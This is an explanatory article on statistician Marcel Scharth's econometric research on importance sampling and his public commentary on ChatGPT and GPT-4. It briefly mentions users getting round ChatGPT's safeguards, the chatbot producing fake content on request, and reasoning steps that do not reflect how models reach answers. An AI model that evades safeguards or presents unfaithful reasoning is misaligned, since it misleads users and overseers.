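# Marcel Scharth: career, research and public writing on AI

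## Training, university posts and teaching

Marcel Scharth is a statistician and econometrician who lectures in business analytics at the University of Sydney Business School. Much of his research concerns risk in financial markets, but general readers are more likely to have come across him in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *The ChatGPT chatbot is blowing people away with its writing skills*, Scharth (2022) explained why the new system was so impressive for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. The University of Sydney republished the article on its website on 8 December, and Route Fifty, an American trade site for state and local government, reprinted it the same month. Radio Adelaide also released an interview with him on 8 December, *The new chatbot in town* (2022), in which he and the breakfast presenter Tom Mann discussed the pros and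 cons of ChatGPT.

Scharth trained in econometrics, the use of statistical methods to measure and forecast economic and financial quantities. Most of his early papers are about volatility, which is roughly how widely a price tends to swing. A share's volatility can't be observed directly, as its price can, so it has to be estimated from the prices. Banks use the estimate to judge how much they could lose in a bad week, and traders use it to price options.

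Scharth's post is in business analytics, the teaching and use of statistics, machine learning and optimisation for business decisions. A retailer might use statistics or machine learning (methods by which a computer learns patterns from examples) to forecast next month's demand for each product, then use optimisation (the search for the best choice within given limits) to decide how much stock to send to each shop. Some people enter the field through statistics, as Scharth did, and others through optimisation, such as Mostafa Khatami, who lectures in business analytics at the University of Wollongong. Khatami studied industrial engineering and then operations research, and works on schedules, the location of services and the movement of goods, according to Studyportals' *Learning to Predict the Future with Business Analytics*.

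### Rio de Janeiro and Amsterdam

The short biography on the back cover of Scharth's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Monte Carlo Methods for State Space Models* (2012), lists bachelor's and master's degrees in economics from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). The Amsterdam library record gives the full surname as Scharth Figueiredo Pinto.

Someone other than Scharth confirms the master's degree. The econometrician Marcelo Medeiros, who taught at PUC-Rio for two decades before moving to the University of Illinois, keeps a long list of former students. Medeiros, in *Curriculum Vitae*, enters a "Marcel Scharth Figueiredo" among the master's students in economics, with the year 2006. Elsewhere in the same document, under dissertation committees, the name is "Marcelo Scharth Figueiredo Pinto". The spellings differ, but the department and the year are the same, and Medeiros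 also lists two journal articles written with "Marcel Scharth", so there is little doubt that this is one person. (Anyone searching for the early work should try all the variants.)

The first of those articles began as a PUC-Rio working paper, also in 2006. It deals with the volatility of Dow Jones shares and is the earliest item on Scharth's author page on RePEc, a large online index of economics research. So Scharth was already writing research papers on volatility, the subject that would occupy him for years, at about the time of his master's degree. Medeiros had taken a doctorate in electrical engineering in 2000, with a thesis partly on neural networks, the broad family of models that includes today's chatbots. In the mid-2000s he taught graduate courses in time-series and financial econometrics. The documented connection between the two men is their work on volatility, so it would be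 a stretch to trace Scharth's articles on AI, sixteen years later, to Medeiros's background in neural networks.

Scharth finished an MPhil, a research master's degree, at the Tinbergen Institute in 2009. The institute is the joint graduate school and research institute in economics, econometrics and finance of Erasmus University Rotterdam, the University of Amsterdam and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. It dates from 1987, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Tinbergen Institute (VU/UvA/EUR)*. Because the universities share the institute, Scharth's biographies name two institutions for a single PhD. Scharth did the doctoral research at Vrije Universiteit, also called VU University Amsterdam, and the Tinbergen Institute published the thesis in 2012 as number 546 in its series.

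The 205-page thesis is about state-space models. These are models of time series in which an unseen quantity, such as volatility, changes over time and can be observed only through noisy data. The thesis presents new Monte Carlo methods, which use large numbers of random draws to approximate calculations that nobody can do exactly, and applies them to economic and financial risk.

Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Supervised PhD Theses* lists Scharth's thesis among those that Siem Jan Koopman supervised. Koopman co-wrote a standard textbook on state-space methods, and eight of the eleven theses listed from 2006 to 2012 have "state space" in the title. Others from those years apply the approach to road safety, French electricity demand and credit risk. Scharth was thus working on the usual subject for Koopman's students, and his thesis concentrated on the computing problems raised by the harder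 state-space models.

Scharth also published with his supervisor, Koopman. *Predicting Time-Varying Parameters with Parameter-Driven and Observation-Driven Models*, a discussion paper by Koopman, Lucas and Scharth dated 6 March 2012, lists all three as affiliated with VU University Amsterdam. From 2009 Scharth also wrote on volatility with David Allen and Michael McAleer. McAleer had written several papers with Medeiros.

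### Sydney

The back cover of Scharth's thesis describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian School of Business, part of the University of New South Wales in Sydney. A postdoctoral fellowship is a fixed-term research post for someone who has recently finished a doctorate. Together with the March discussion paper, the back cover suggests that he moved to Australia during 2012, though discussion papers sometimes carry an address that an author has already left.

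After the University of New South Wales, Scharth became a lecturer at the University of Sydney. Lecturers in Australia normally teach and do research, and their rank is roughly that of an assistant professor in the United States. The fullest account of the post is the University of Sydney Business School's *Marcel Scharth*, an undated four-paragraph profile that doesn't give the year he started.

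Academics usually supply the text of their own university profiles, and years can pass before anyone revises it. A profile is therefore good evidence of how a person wants to present their career and fairly good evidence of their degrees and posts, which colleagues could easily check, but poor evidence of what is true today. The University of Sydney Business School writes that Scharth "currently teaches" certain courses, but "currently" could refer to almost any year since Scharth's appointment.

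Radio Adelaide and the Route Fifty reprint also describe Scharth as a lecturer in business analytics at Sydney. This adds little confirmation, because news outlets usually get such descriptions from the contributor or the contributor's employer. All of these descriptions probably come from the same source. The two outlets do show that he held the lectureship in December 2022, which the profile alone does not establish.

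The RePEc page places Scharth in the Discipline of Business Analytics, a department of the Business School, but its list of his papers is incomplete. Authors maintain these lists themselves, and his stops in 2014, probably because it was no longer updated rather than because he stopped doing research. It also omits the March 2012 paper with Koopman and Lucas, and any papers in the *Journal of Econometrics*, *The Review of Economics and Statistics* or the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics*, the three journals that the Business School highlights when it describes his publications.

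The University of Sydney Business School lists Scharth's research interests as Bayesian methods, computational statistics, statistical learning, time series and causal inference. Bayesian methods use data to update a probability distribution over unknown quantities. Causal inference tries to distinguish cause from correlation, for instance whether a price cut raised sales or only coincided with a busy season. These interests are broader than those of the thesis and less focused on finance.

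Scharth is also affiliated with the university's Centre for Translational Data Science, which aims to bring methods for analysing data into other fields. The Business School describes Scharth's part as cross-disciplinary research with partners in universities and industry. It names no project or partner, so the affiliation indicates little beyond an interest in applied work.

The same page lists four pieces under the heading "From this author", on jobs for refugees, investors who want a more sustainable capitalism, controlled burning to protect forests, and net zero emissions. None has a byline there, and websites often fill such a space automatically, so the heading alone is not enough evidence to credit Scharth with any of them. The forest piece concerns an optimisation model, which falls within business analytics, but the other three are far from anything in his research.

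### Teaching and Effective Altruism

The University of Sydney Business School lists two teaching areas for Scharth, statistical learning and advanced statistics. Statistical learning is the part of statistics that overlaps with machine learning. It mainly involves building models from past data that predict new cases well, such as which customers will cancel a subscription or which borrowers will default. Advanced statistics is a looser label that could cover most things beyond a first course.

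The difficulty lies in the word "new". A model can match the past almost perfectly and still fail on next month's customers, because it has absorbed accidents of the old data along with the real patterns. Textbooks in the subject express this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is error from a model too simple to capture the pattern, variance is error from a model so flexible that it would have turned out quite differently on another sample, and noise is what no model could predict. Making a model more flexible usually lowers bias and raises variance, so the analyst has to balance the two, typically by testing each candidate model on data held back from the fitting.

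This is relevant to Scharth's approach, which, according to the Business School, combines conceptual understanding and statistical reasoning with computational skills. With modern software, a student can fit a very flexible model in a line or two of code. When the model predicts badly, students need computational skills to discover it and conceptual understanding to know why, so a course that left out either would serve future analysts poorly. Scharth also states a preference for applications that connect statistics with business decisions. For the cancelled subscriptions, that would mean asking what the company should do about the customers the model flags and what a wrong prediction would cost.

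According to the profile, Scharth also has a strong interest in the science of learning, online education and new teaching methods, "in particular the use of problem-based learning". In problem-based learning, students start with a problem and learn the theory as they need it, usually in groups guided by a teacher. Medical schools made the method popular. A business analytics class might start with a shop's sales records and the question of how much to order, before any lecture on forecasting. The profile describes Scharth's aims as a teacher and is not evidence of whether students learn more this way.

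The University of Sydney Business School writes at the end of its biography of Scharth that he "pursues professional and community engagement on Effective Altruism, including research collaborations". Effective Altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and to act on the answer. Its causes include global health, the treatment of farm animals and the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.

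Although AI is one of the movement's causes, nothing in the Business School's sentence links the collaborations to Scharth's ChatGPT articles. The school specifies no cause, organisation or collaborator, and many people in the movement work on malaria or poverty and have no particular position on AI. A statistician interested in causal inference would be useful in that sort of work too, but it is unclear whether the collaborations were about this.

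## Research on estimating models with hidden variables

Scharth's technical papers are much easier to trace than his Effective Altruism work. Many of them address how to fit a model when nobody can observe the quantity that drives the data. The four papers below date from 2011 to 2013, when Scharth was in Amsterdam and then at the University of New South Wales, although he and his co-authors revised some of them later. All four are about statistical computing, not language models or AI safety.

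### The likelihood of a share's returns

Take the daily returns on a share, meaning the percentage changes in its price. For months the price may move by a fraction of a percent a day, and then come weeks when it moves by three or four. A simple model of this has two equations:

$$y_t = e^{x_t/2}\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \eta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the return on day $t$, $x_t$ is the logarithm of that day's unobserved variance, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random shocks. This is a small state-space model in which the right-hand equation describes how the hidden volatility changes from one day to the next, and the left-hand equation describes how it generates noisy data. The parameter $\phi$ determines how long volatile periods last. At 0.98, a typical value for daily share returns, half of a jump in $x$ remains after about 34 trading days, compared with about seven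 days at 0.9.

To choose between such values, statisticians compare likelihoods. The likelihood is the probability density that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed data. If the path of the volatility were known, this would be a matter of multiplying one term per day. Since it isn't, the calculation has to cover every path that the volatility could have taken:

$$L(\theta)=\int\Bigl[\,p(x_1)\,p(x_2|x_1)\cdots p(x_n|x_{n-1})\Bigr]\Bigl[\,p(y_1|x_1)\cdots p(y_n|x_n)\Bigr]\,dx$$

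The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $x$ for the whole volatility path $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Each $p(x_t|x_{t-1})$ measures how plausible the volatility's move from the previous day is, and each $p(y_t|x_t)$ measures how well the day's return fits that day's volatility. Ten years of trading gives about 2,500 returns, so the integral has about 2,500 dimensions.

When all the relationships are linear and all the shocks are normal, a recursive formula called the Kalman filter gives the exact answer. The formula does not apply to the volatility model because $x_t$ enters through an exponential. With a single hidden variable, one can still integrate numerically on a grid, one day at a time, but a grid of 100 points for one variable grows to a million points for three.

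### Importance sampling, and how it breaks down

Importance sampling estimates an integral by drawing from a convenient distribution and weighting each draw to correct for the difference. For the likelihood, each draw is a whole path $x^{(i)}$ from a proposal distribution $q$:

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{p(y|x^{(i)})\,p(x^{(i)})}{q(x^{(i)})}$$

The numerator is the path's contribution to the integral. Dividing by $q$ corrects for how often $q$ produces such a path, so a path produced twice as often counts half as much each time. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) for any $q$ that can produce every path that contributes to the integral. The choice of $q$ strongly affects how much the estimate scatters around the right answer.

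An example with one hidden number shows this. Suppose that $x$ is $N(0,1)$, that is, normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The observation is $y = x$ plus independent $N(0,1)$ noise, and it comes out at $y=2$. This integral has an exact answer, because $y$ must be $N(0,2)$:

$$L=\frac{e^{-1}}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\approx 0.104$$

The easiest choice of $q$ is the prior, the distribution of $x$ before observing $y$. The $p(x)$ terms then cancel, and the weight is the density of $y$ given $x$. A draw at 2 gets a weight of 0.399, and a draw at −1 gets 0.004. Most draws land around 0, so a minority supply most of the total. The relative variance of the weights (their variance divided by their squared mean) is about 1.25, so 125 draws give a standard error of 10%.

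Now let $q$ be the posterior, the distribution of $x$ once $y$ is known, which here is $N(1,\tfrac12)$. Every weight equals 0.104, so a single draw gives the likelihood exactly. But computing those weights requires the full posterior density, whose normalising constant is the likelihood we wanted to find. We therefore aim for a $q$ close to the posterior, which makes the weights nearly equal.

Next suppose that there are ten independent hidden numbers, each with its own observation of 2, and that each draw is a set of ten $x$'s from the prior. The weights multiply, and so do their relative second moments:

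$$2.249^{10}-1\approx 3{,}310$$

A 10% standard error now takes about 331,000 draws, and with twenty observations it takes more than a billion. In this example one could estimate the ten likelihoods separately and multiply them, but a share's volatility today depends on its volatility yesterday, so the days can't be treated separately. A better $q$ doesn't solve the problem either. If it reduced the factor from 2.249 to 1.001 per day, 10,000 days of data would still give a relative variance of about 22,000.

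### Fewer random draws

The first of the four papers, *Numerically Accelerated Importance Sampling for Nonlinear Non-Gaussian State Space Models* (Koopman, Lucas and Scharth, 2011), shows how to find a good $q$ with little computation. It builds on efficient importance sampling (EIS), which Richard and Zhang published in 2007. EIS tunes $q$ by simulating paths and running a regression for every day, several times over. The 2011 paper takes $q$ from a linear model with normal shocks, so the Kalman filter and a companion backward pass give each day's distribution under $q$ exactly. Tuning then needs only a one-dimensional integral per day, which a weighted sum over 20 fixed points computes almost exactly, and random draws are used only at the last step.

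This also removed a bias that arises when the same random numbers are used for both tuning and estimating. In simulations with $\phi=0.9$ and 20 draws, the bias of EIS was ten times its standard deviation. Switching to the new method with 200 draws cut the error by 95%, partly because there were ten times as many draws. With $\phi=0.98$ and 200 draws, a faster variant of EIS was slightly more accurate, but the new method took a quarter of the time. In the journal version, Koopman, Lucas and Scharth (2015) also fitted a model with several volatility components to US stock returns.

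### Particle efficient importance sampling

A better $q$ slows the exponential growth but doesn't stop it. In *Particle Efficient Importance Sampling*, Scharth and Kohn (2013) addressed the growth by combining EIS with resampling, an idea from particle filters. A particle filter extends a set of candidate paths, called particles, one day of data at a time. Every so often, it drops paths with tiny weights and copies those with large ones. Without this step, one path eventually holds nearly all the weight, and the computing time spent on the others is wasted.

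The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Simulate a few paths (50 in the simulation study). Working backwards from the last day, use least squares to fit a proposal for each $x_t$. The fit reflects that day's return, the usual movement of the volatility, and a term $\chi_{t+1}(x_t)$, which measures roughly how well the later returns fit a path that stands at $x_t$ today. Repeat with paths from the improved proposal.
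2. Start again from day 1 and go forward. Draw each particle's $x_t$ from the fitted proposal and update its weight $W_t$ as in ordinary importance sampling.
3. Multiply each weight by $\chi_{t+1}(x_t)$ to get a "forward weight".
4. Rescale the forward weights to sum to one and compute the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. With four particles this is 4 if the weights are equal, and about 1.06 if one particle has 97% of the weight and the others 1% each.
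5. If the effective sample size is below 90% of the number of particles, draw a new set of particles with probabilities equal to the forward weights. Give the survivors equal weights, and divide by $\chi_{t+1}(x_t)$ in the next update to undo the advantage that some of them received.
6. Multiply the daily contributions together to get the likelihood estimate, which is still unbiased.

The forward weights are the new part. When a crash follows a calm day, the proposal already draws high volatility on the calm day because it is fitted to the whole series. The ordinary weights depend only on returns up to that day, so they give those high-volatility paths little weight, and resampling by these weights would delete the paths just before they are needed.

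Scharth and Kohn tested the method on simulated returns from four volatility models. Three describe a single share whose volatility has a slow and a fast component and tends to rise when the price falls (the "leverage effect"). They differ in how often extreme shocks occur. The fourth describes two shares, each with its own volatility, and a changing correlation between them. For each model, they simulated 500 series at lengths of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 days, and estimated each likelihood twenty times with 50 particles.

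The main alternatives tested were standard EIS and the bootstrap filter, the simplest particle filter, which moves particles according to the model alone and uses the data only to weight them. An auxiliary particle filter, which resamples particles using a rough estimate of how well they will fit the next day's data, did about as well as the bootstrap filter. A filter that builds a separate proposal for each particle was slightly more accurate but took over twenty times as long, so it performed far worse once computing time was counted.

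The table gives results for series of 10,000 days. The middle columns show the variance of the estimated log-likelihood, and the last two show how many times more efficient particle EIS was than the bootstrap filter after allowing for computing time.

| Test model | Bootstrap filter | Standard EIS | Particle EIS | Gain with 50 particles | Gain with very many particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share, fat-tailed returns | 34.9 | 0.027 | 0.004 | about 580 | about 5,800 |
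| One share, near-normal returns | 40.6 | 0.152 | 0.011 | about 260 | about 2,600 |
| One share, fat-tailed volatility shocks | 36.0 | 0.291 | 0.056 | about 14 | about 110 |
| Two shares | 192 | 1.003 | 0.048 | about 450 | about 2,900 |

Scharth and Kohn report gains of 112 to 5,812 times over the bootstrap filter. Those figures assume so many particles that the time spent fitting the proposal no longer matters. The gains with 50 particles are about a tenth as large, which is still very large, and they are the better guide because the method's appeal is that it needs only a few particles.

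Comparing particle EIS with standard EIS shows the effect of resampling. In the two-share model, quadrupling the length of the series multiplied the variance of standard EIS by more than eleven, from 0.087 to 1.003. The variance of particle EIS grew only in proportion to the length, from 0.012 to 0.048. At 10,000 days, particle EIS reduced the variance by about 80% to 95% relative to standard EIS across the models, and took almost no extra time.

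Scharth and Kohn then used Bayesian inference to fit the two-share model to 5,797 daily returns on IBM and General Electric from 1990 to 2012. By their calculation, particle EIS needed 10 particles to match a bootstrap filter with about 15,000. They also ran a standard Bayesian algorithm that moves step by step through possible parameter values and accepts or rejects each move. It accepted 42% of moves in a 4.8-hour run with particle EIS, and 12% in a 79.5-hour run with the bootstrap filter. The bootstrap run used only 5,000 particles because the recommended number would have taken too long.

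All these tests used volatility models, for which good proposals already existed. Scharth and Kohn warn that designing a proposal for a whole path is highly specific to the model, so gains this large may not carry over to other models. The estimate also jumps slightly as the parameters change, because resampling picks different particles. This makes it harder to find the parameters that maximise the likelihood, but does no harm in Bayesian work.

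### Weights with infinite variance

The standard errors in the worked example are meaningful only if the weights have a finite variance. That variance can be infinite when the tails of $q$ are too thin. A path from far out in the tails can then occasionally get a very large weight, and the average converges slowly or erratically. *On the existence of moments for high dimensional importance sampling* (Pitt, Tran and colleagues, 2013), which Scharth co-wrote, gives a condition that analysts can check in advance. With one normal hidden variable, and data such as counts or share returns, a normal $q$ needs more than half the variance of the prior. With many hidden variables, the matrix $2Q-Q^*$ must be positive definite, where $Q$ and $Q^*$ are the inverse covariance matrices of the prior and of $q$. If $q$ fails, the remedy is to take 10% of draws from a widened version that passes and the rest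 from the original.

The remedy's practical benefit was uneven. In simulated count data, a standard sampler failed the check in every series. At extreme parameter values, the remedy cut the variance of the weights by 99.95%, but the error of the likelihood estimates fell by only 3%. With seizure counts from 59 epilepsy patients, each step of a Bayesian algorithm was about 1.5 times as informative with the remedy as with a common heavy-tailed alternative, but also 36% slower, leaving a net gain of under 10%. Pitt and his co-authors describe the remedy as insurance against bad behaviour, which seems right.

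### Bayesian inference with an estimated likelihood

All of this work produces an estimate of the likelihood, whereas the formulas of Bayesian inference call for the exact value. Tran, Scharth and colleagues (2013), in *Importance Sampling Squared for Bayesian Inference and Model Choice with Estimated Likelihoods*, proved that an unbiased estimate will do. Their method draws parameter values $\theta_i$ from a proposal $g$ and gives each one the weight

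$$\tilde w_i=\frac{p(\theta_i)\,\hat L(\theta_i)}{g(\theta_i)}$$

where $p(\theta_i)$ is the prior density. Importance sampling over parameters thus contains importance sampling over hidden variables, hence "squared". As the number of parameter draws grows, the results converge to the correct ones even if each likelihood estimate uses a single particle.

Using an estimated likelihood increases the variance of the final results, by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2}$ if the errors in the log-likelihood are normal with variance $\sigma^2$. For the fat-tailed one-share model in the table, that factor would be 1.004 with particle EIS and more than a quadrillion with a 50-particle bootstrap filter. More particles reduce $\sigma^2$ but take longer to run. When there is no fixed set-up time, the computing time needed for a given precision is proportional to $e^{\sigma^2}/\sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma^2=1$.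 Using four times the optimal number of particles roughly doubles this time, while using a quarter of the optimal number multiplies it by five, so Tran and colleagues recommend erring on the high side.

They tried the method on a survey in which 79 women each said, in 32 scenarios, whether they would have a Pap smear test. Its mean squared errors were about 70% lower than those of a rival Bayesian algorithm using the same proposal, and 78% lower in a richer model. The method also yields the marginal likelihood, the average likelihood over the prior, which statisticians use to compare models. For the survey data, it was about 20 times higher for the richer model, in which some people choose more erratically than others. For 23 years of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, two particles per likelihood estimate were enough. The method's main weakness is that it needs a good $g$, which can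 be hard to find when a model has many parameters.

### An extension by other researchers

Grothe, Kleppe and Liesenfeld (2018), working in Germany and Norway, extended particle EIS in *The Gibbs Sampler with Particle Efficient Importance Sampling for State-Space Models*, partly to avoid having to design such a proposal. They put it inside particle Gibbs, an algorithm that alternates between drawing the parameters given a hidden path and drawing a new path given the parameters. Ordinary particle Gibbs tends to get stuck because repeated resampling leaves the new path identical to the old one over most of the early dates. The researchers resampled only every 500 days in one version, and in another gave the old path a chance to acquire a different history at each date. They also showed that, with a perfect fit, $\chi_{t+1}(x_t)$ is the density of all later data given today's hidden state, which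 explains why Scharth and Kohn's forward weights work.

Their results are a useful independent test of particle EIS, which others invented. With a simple volatility model for the S&P 500, the bootstrap filter did as well per hour of computing as the best version with particle EIS. With US Treasury bill rates, where the data determine the hidden rate very precisely, the bootstrap version gave distorted parameter estimates and the versions with particle EIS did not. With a model of daily covariance matrices for five shares, which had 26 parameters and 12,570 hidden values, particle EIS with 30 particles explored the hidden paths well in 133 minutes. The bootstrap filter with 1,000 particles took 225 minutes and still got stuck on some dates.

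## Articles on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Scharth's articles on AI contain no mathematics and connect to his university work through his teaching. In his December 2022 article on ChatGPT, he writes that the chatbot caught his attention by correctly answering exam questions he had set for undergraduate and postgraduate students, including some that required coding. He adds that other academics had similar results. He wrote about GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, each within days of its launch.

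### ChatGPT, December 2022

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to understand and generate it. At each step, the network gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in books, news articles and web pages. Scharth argues that such a model builds an abstract representation of the knowledge in its training data, which is why its answers are relevant as well as grammatical.

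Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model that only continues text might well produce "What is the capital of Spain?" instead of an answer, because the web has many lists of quiz questions. OpenAI designed GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, to continue text. Scharth attributes much of the improvement since then to training on human feedback, which means adjusting a language model using people's example answers and their ratings of its outputs.

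The process starts with people writing example conversations for the model to imitate, which is the part that Scharth describes. People then compare the model's own answers to the same prompt. A second network learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score $r$, so that the scores predict which answer people will choose:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Lastly, the language model answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts it to make the following quantity as large as possible:

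$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average score. The KL term measures how far the adjusted model $\pi$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd answers that the scoring network overrates.

According to Scharth, this training made ChatGPT more helpful and better at refusing inappropriate requests. He considered it an advance in "human-aligned AI systems", roughly those that behave as people want. He called it the first popular model to use the method, since OpenAI had trained an earlier model, InstructGPT, in a similar way. He also reported that users had already found ways round the safeguards and that the chatbot would often write fake content when asked. He added that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's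 questions, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because they were too inaccurate.

The emphasis on feedback looked sound a few months later, in March 2023, when Scharth judged GPT-4 much better than the first ChatGPT at declining inappropriate requests. He pointed out that OpenAI's technical report showed how badly GPT-4 could behave without feedback training. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4, had become notorious for erratic replies, but Scharth expected the new ChatGPT to avoid this because OpenAI seemed to have adjusted it heavily with human feedback.

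But the scores measure what people approve of, which is not always true. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

The same difficulty affects Scharth's proposed "confidence indicator", which would use user feedback to show how confident the model was in an answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it. The indicator is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about four in five of the answers marked 80% are correct. Users can judge whether code runs, but most people who ask about a medicine or a tax rule do so because they don't know the answer. Their ratings would be a poor guide to accuracy on the questions where they most need one. An indicator calibrated on answers checked by experts would be more trustworthy.

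In the article, Scharth suggested ChatGPT as an alternative to Google because it answered questions directly, though he noted that it had no access to new information. That limitation was out of date almost immediately. By March 2023, he was describing Bing as a search engine that gave people another way to use GPT-4.

### Originality and professional writers

Scharth closed the December article by arguing that AI systems remain "a reflection of their training data" and lack the human capacity for originality and critical thinking. He saw no sign that ChatGPT would replace professional writers any time soon.

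The view of originality was reasonable in 2022 and still had support two years later. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes a widely read blog on language models, quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on o1, which OpenAI had just released. With many hints, o1 could reach a correct solution, but in Tao's experience it "did not generate the key conceptual ideas on its own". Tao compared working with o1 to advising a mediocre graduate student, an improvement on earlier models, which he had found closer to an incompetent one.

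*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., November 2025) presents case studies in which OpenAI's GPT-5 contributed new steps to ongoing research. The model could sometimes supply something the researchers didn't have, but the collection can't show how often it helps, because half of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI and people choose case studies partly because they went well.

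In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model was not built specially for mathematics, and it solved the problem in a single attempt. Tao and Google DeepMind had also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics.

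A solution to an open problem can't have been sitting in the training data, so these results refute the strong version of Scharth's claim, at least in mathematics. A weaker version may survive. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that such models probably perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning but closer to matching patterns. On this account a model stitches together pieces of the written reasoning in its training data. That would make it a reflection of the data in one sense, while its results could still be new. (A good deal of human mathematics also consists of combining known techniques in a way that nobody had tried.)

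None of this settles whether AI will replace professional writers. Scharth argued that writers have an originality that AI lacks, but plenty of paid writing, such as product descriptions and routine press releases, needs little originality. A cheap, competent chatbot could take over that work even if he had been right about AI. But readers of a memoir may want a human author however inventive AI becomes. Scharth also gave no date for his prediction, and "any time soon" could mean one year or ten years.

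### GPT-4, March 2023

GPT-4 came out a little over three months after ChatGPT. In *Evolution not revolution*, Scharth (2023) described it as essentially a scaled-up GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) with safety improvements, and so "not a new paradigm in AI research". Scharth inferred this from how the model behaved, because OpenAI had published no details of how it built GPT-4, a decision Scharth called controversial.

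Scharth acknowledged GPT-4's improvements. It could handle about 25,000 words of text, compared with about 3,000 for ChatGPT. He tested this by pasting in the whole Wikipedia article on artificial intelligence and asking a specific question about it, and got an accurate answer. GPT-4 also accepted images and could explain why a meme was funny. Scharth treated this as part of a wider trend, since Microsoft's Kosmos-1 had accepted images a few weeks earlier and Google had extended its PaLM model to images and data from robots' sensors.

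GPT-4's performance on standardised tests stood out most to Scharth. According to OpenAI, it scored in the top 10% on a simulated US bar exam, the test that lawyers must pass to practise, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. A percentile depends on the comparison group, and the same score ranks higher among people retaking the exam after failing it than among first-time candidates. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is therefore firmer evidence than the top-10% rank.

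There is a deeper problem with using exams like this, including the ones that Scharth tried on ChatGPT. An exam samples a small part of a course, and it works because a student who can answer the sample has usually learned much of the rest. A language model may have read thousands of similar questions, and its ability to answer them may say little about what else it can do. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the practice of measuring AI with tests of human ability "fundamentally misleading". That goes a bit far, since a jump from the bottom tenth to the top tenth must reflect some real gain, but a high mark does not make a model a competent lawyer. (The headline is already out of date, because the best models now do well on that exam.)

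Scharth contrasted the exam results with the finding that human judges preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the most advanced version of GPT-3.5 only about 61% of the time. He wrote that one could use this to argue that the improvement was only incremental in many practical situations. Under the scoring formula above, 61% corresponds to a modest lead of about 0.45 points.

However, an average like this can hide a large improvement on difficult tasks. Suppose that both models do equally well on 78% of prompts, so the judges effectively choose at random, and that the judges always prefer GPT-4 on the other 22%. They would then prefer GPT-4 on 61% of all prompts (half of the 78%, plus the 22%). Someone who asks for difficult code would notice a great improvement, while someone who only asks for recipes would notice none. Scharth's wording is consistent with this, because he wrote of "many"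 situations and also reported large gains on some exams but none in English language and art history.

Scharth's forecast that GPT-4 would intensify competition between the major AI labs and attract more investment was fairly safe. Duolingo, Khan Academy, Morgan Stanley and the Icelandic government were already building services with the model. By May 2024, he was naming Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus among its competitors.

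### Scale and reasoning models

GPT-4 was more reliable than earlier models but still made reasoning errors and invented information. Scharth described a debate over whether more data and computing power would eventually fix these problems or whether AI needed a different approach, but he did not take a side. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did, writing in an essay republished by the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that GPT-4 solved none of the core problems of truthfulness and reliability. Both men considered GPT-4 clearly better than its predecessors but not a revolution, which Marcus took as a sign that scaling was failing.

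Later models did not fully support either position. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The idea grew out of a 2022 finding that language models do better on simple logic and mathematics when asked to work step by step. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that o1 brought a second kind of scaling. Developers already knew that more computing power in training produced better models, and o1 showed that using more of it while answering produced better answers. IEEE Spectrum reported that GPT-4.5 disappointed people despite being the largest model OpenAI had made. More computing power did help, but much of the benefit came from using it when the model answers, not only in training.

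Progress has been greatest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points to large gains in mathematics, science and coding. In these fields, training can often reward correct results directly instead of relying on what human raters like, which avoids one weakness of training on human feedback. This helps less with questions about history or legal disputes, where there may be no quick way to check an answer.

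Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the models' reasoning. Researchers at Apple reported "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, but reasoning models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The steps a model writes out also may not show how it reached its answer. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall.

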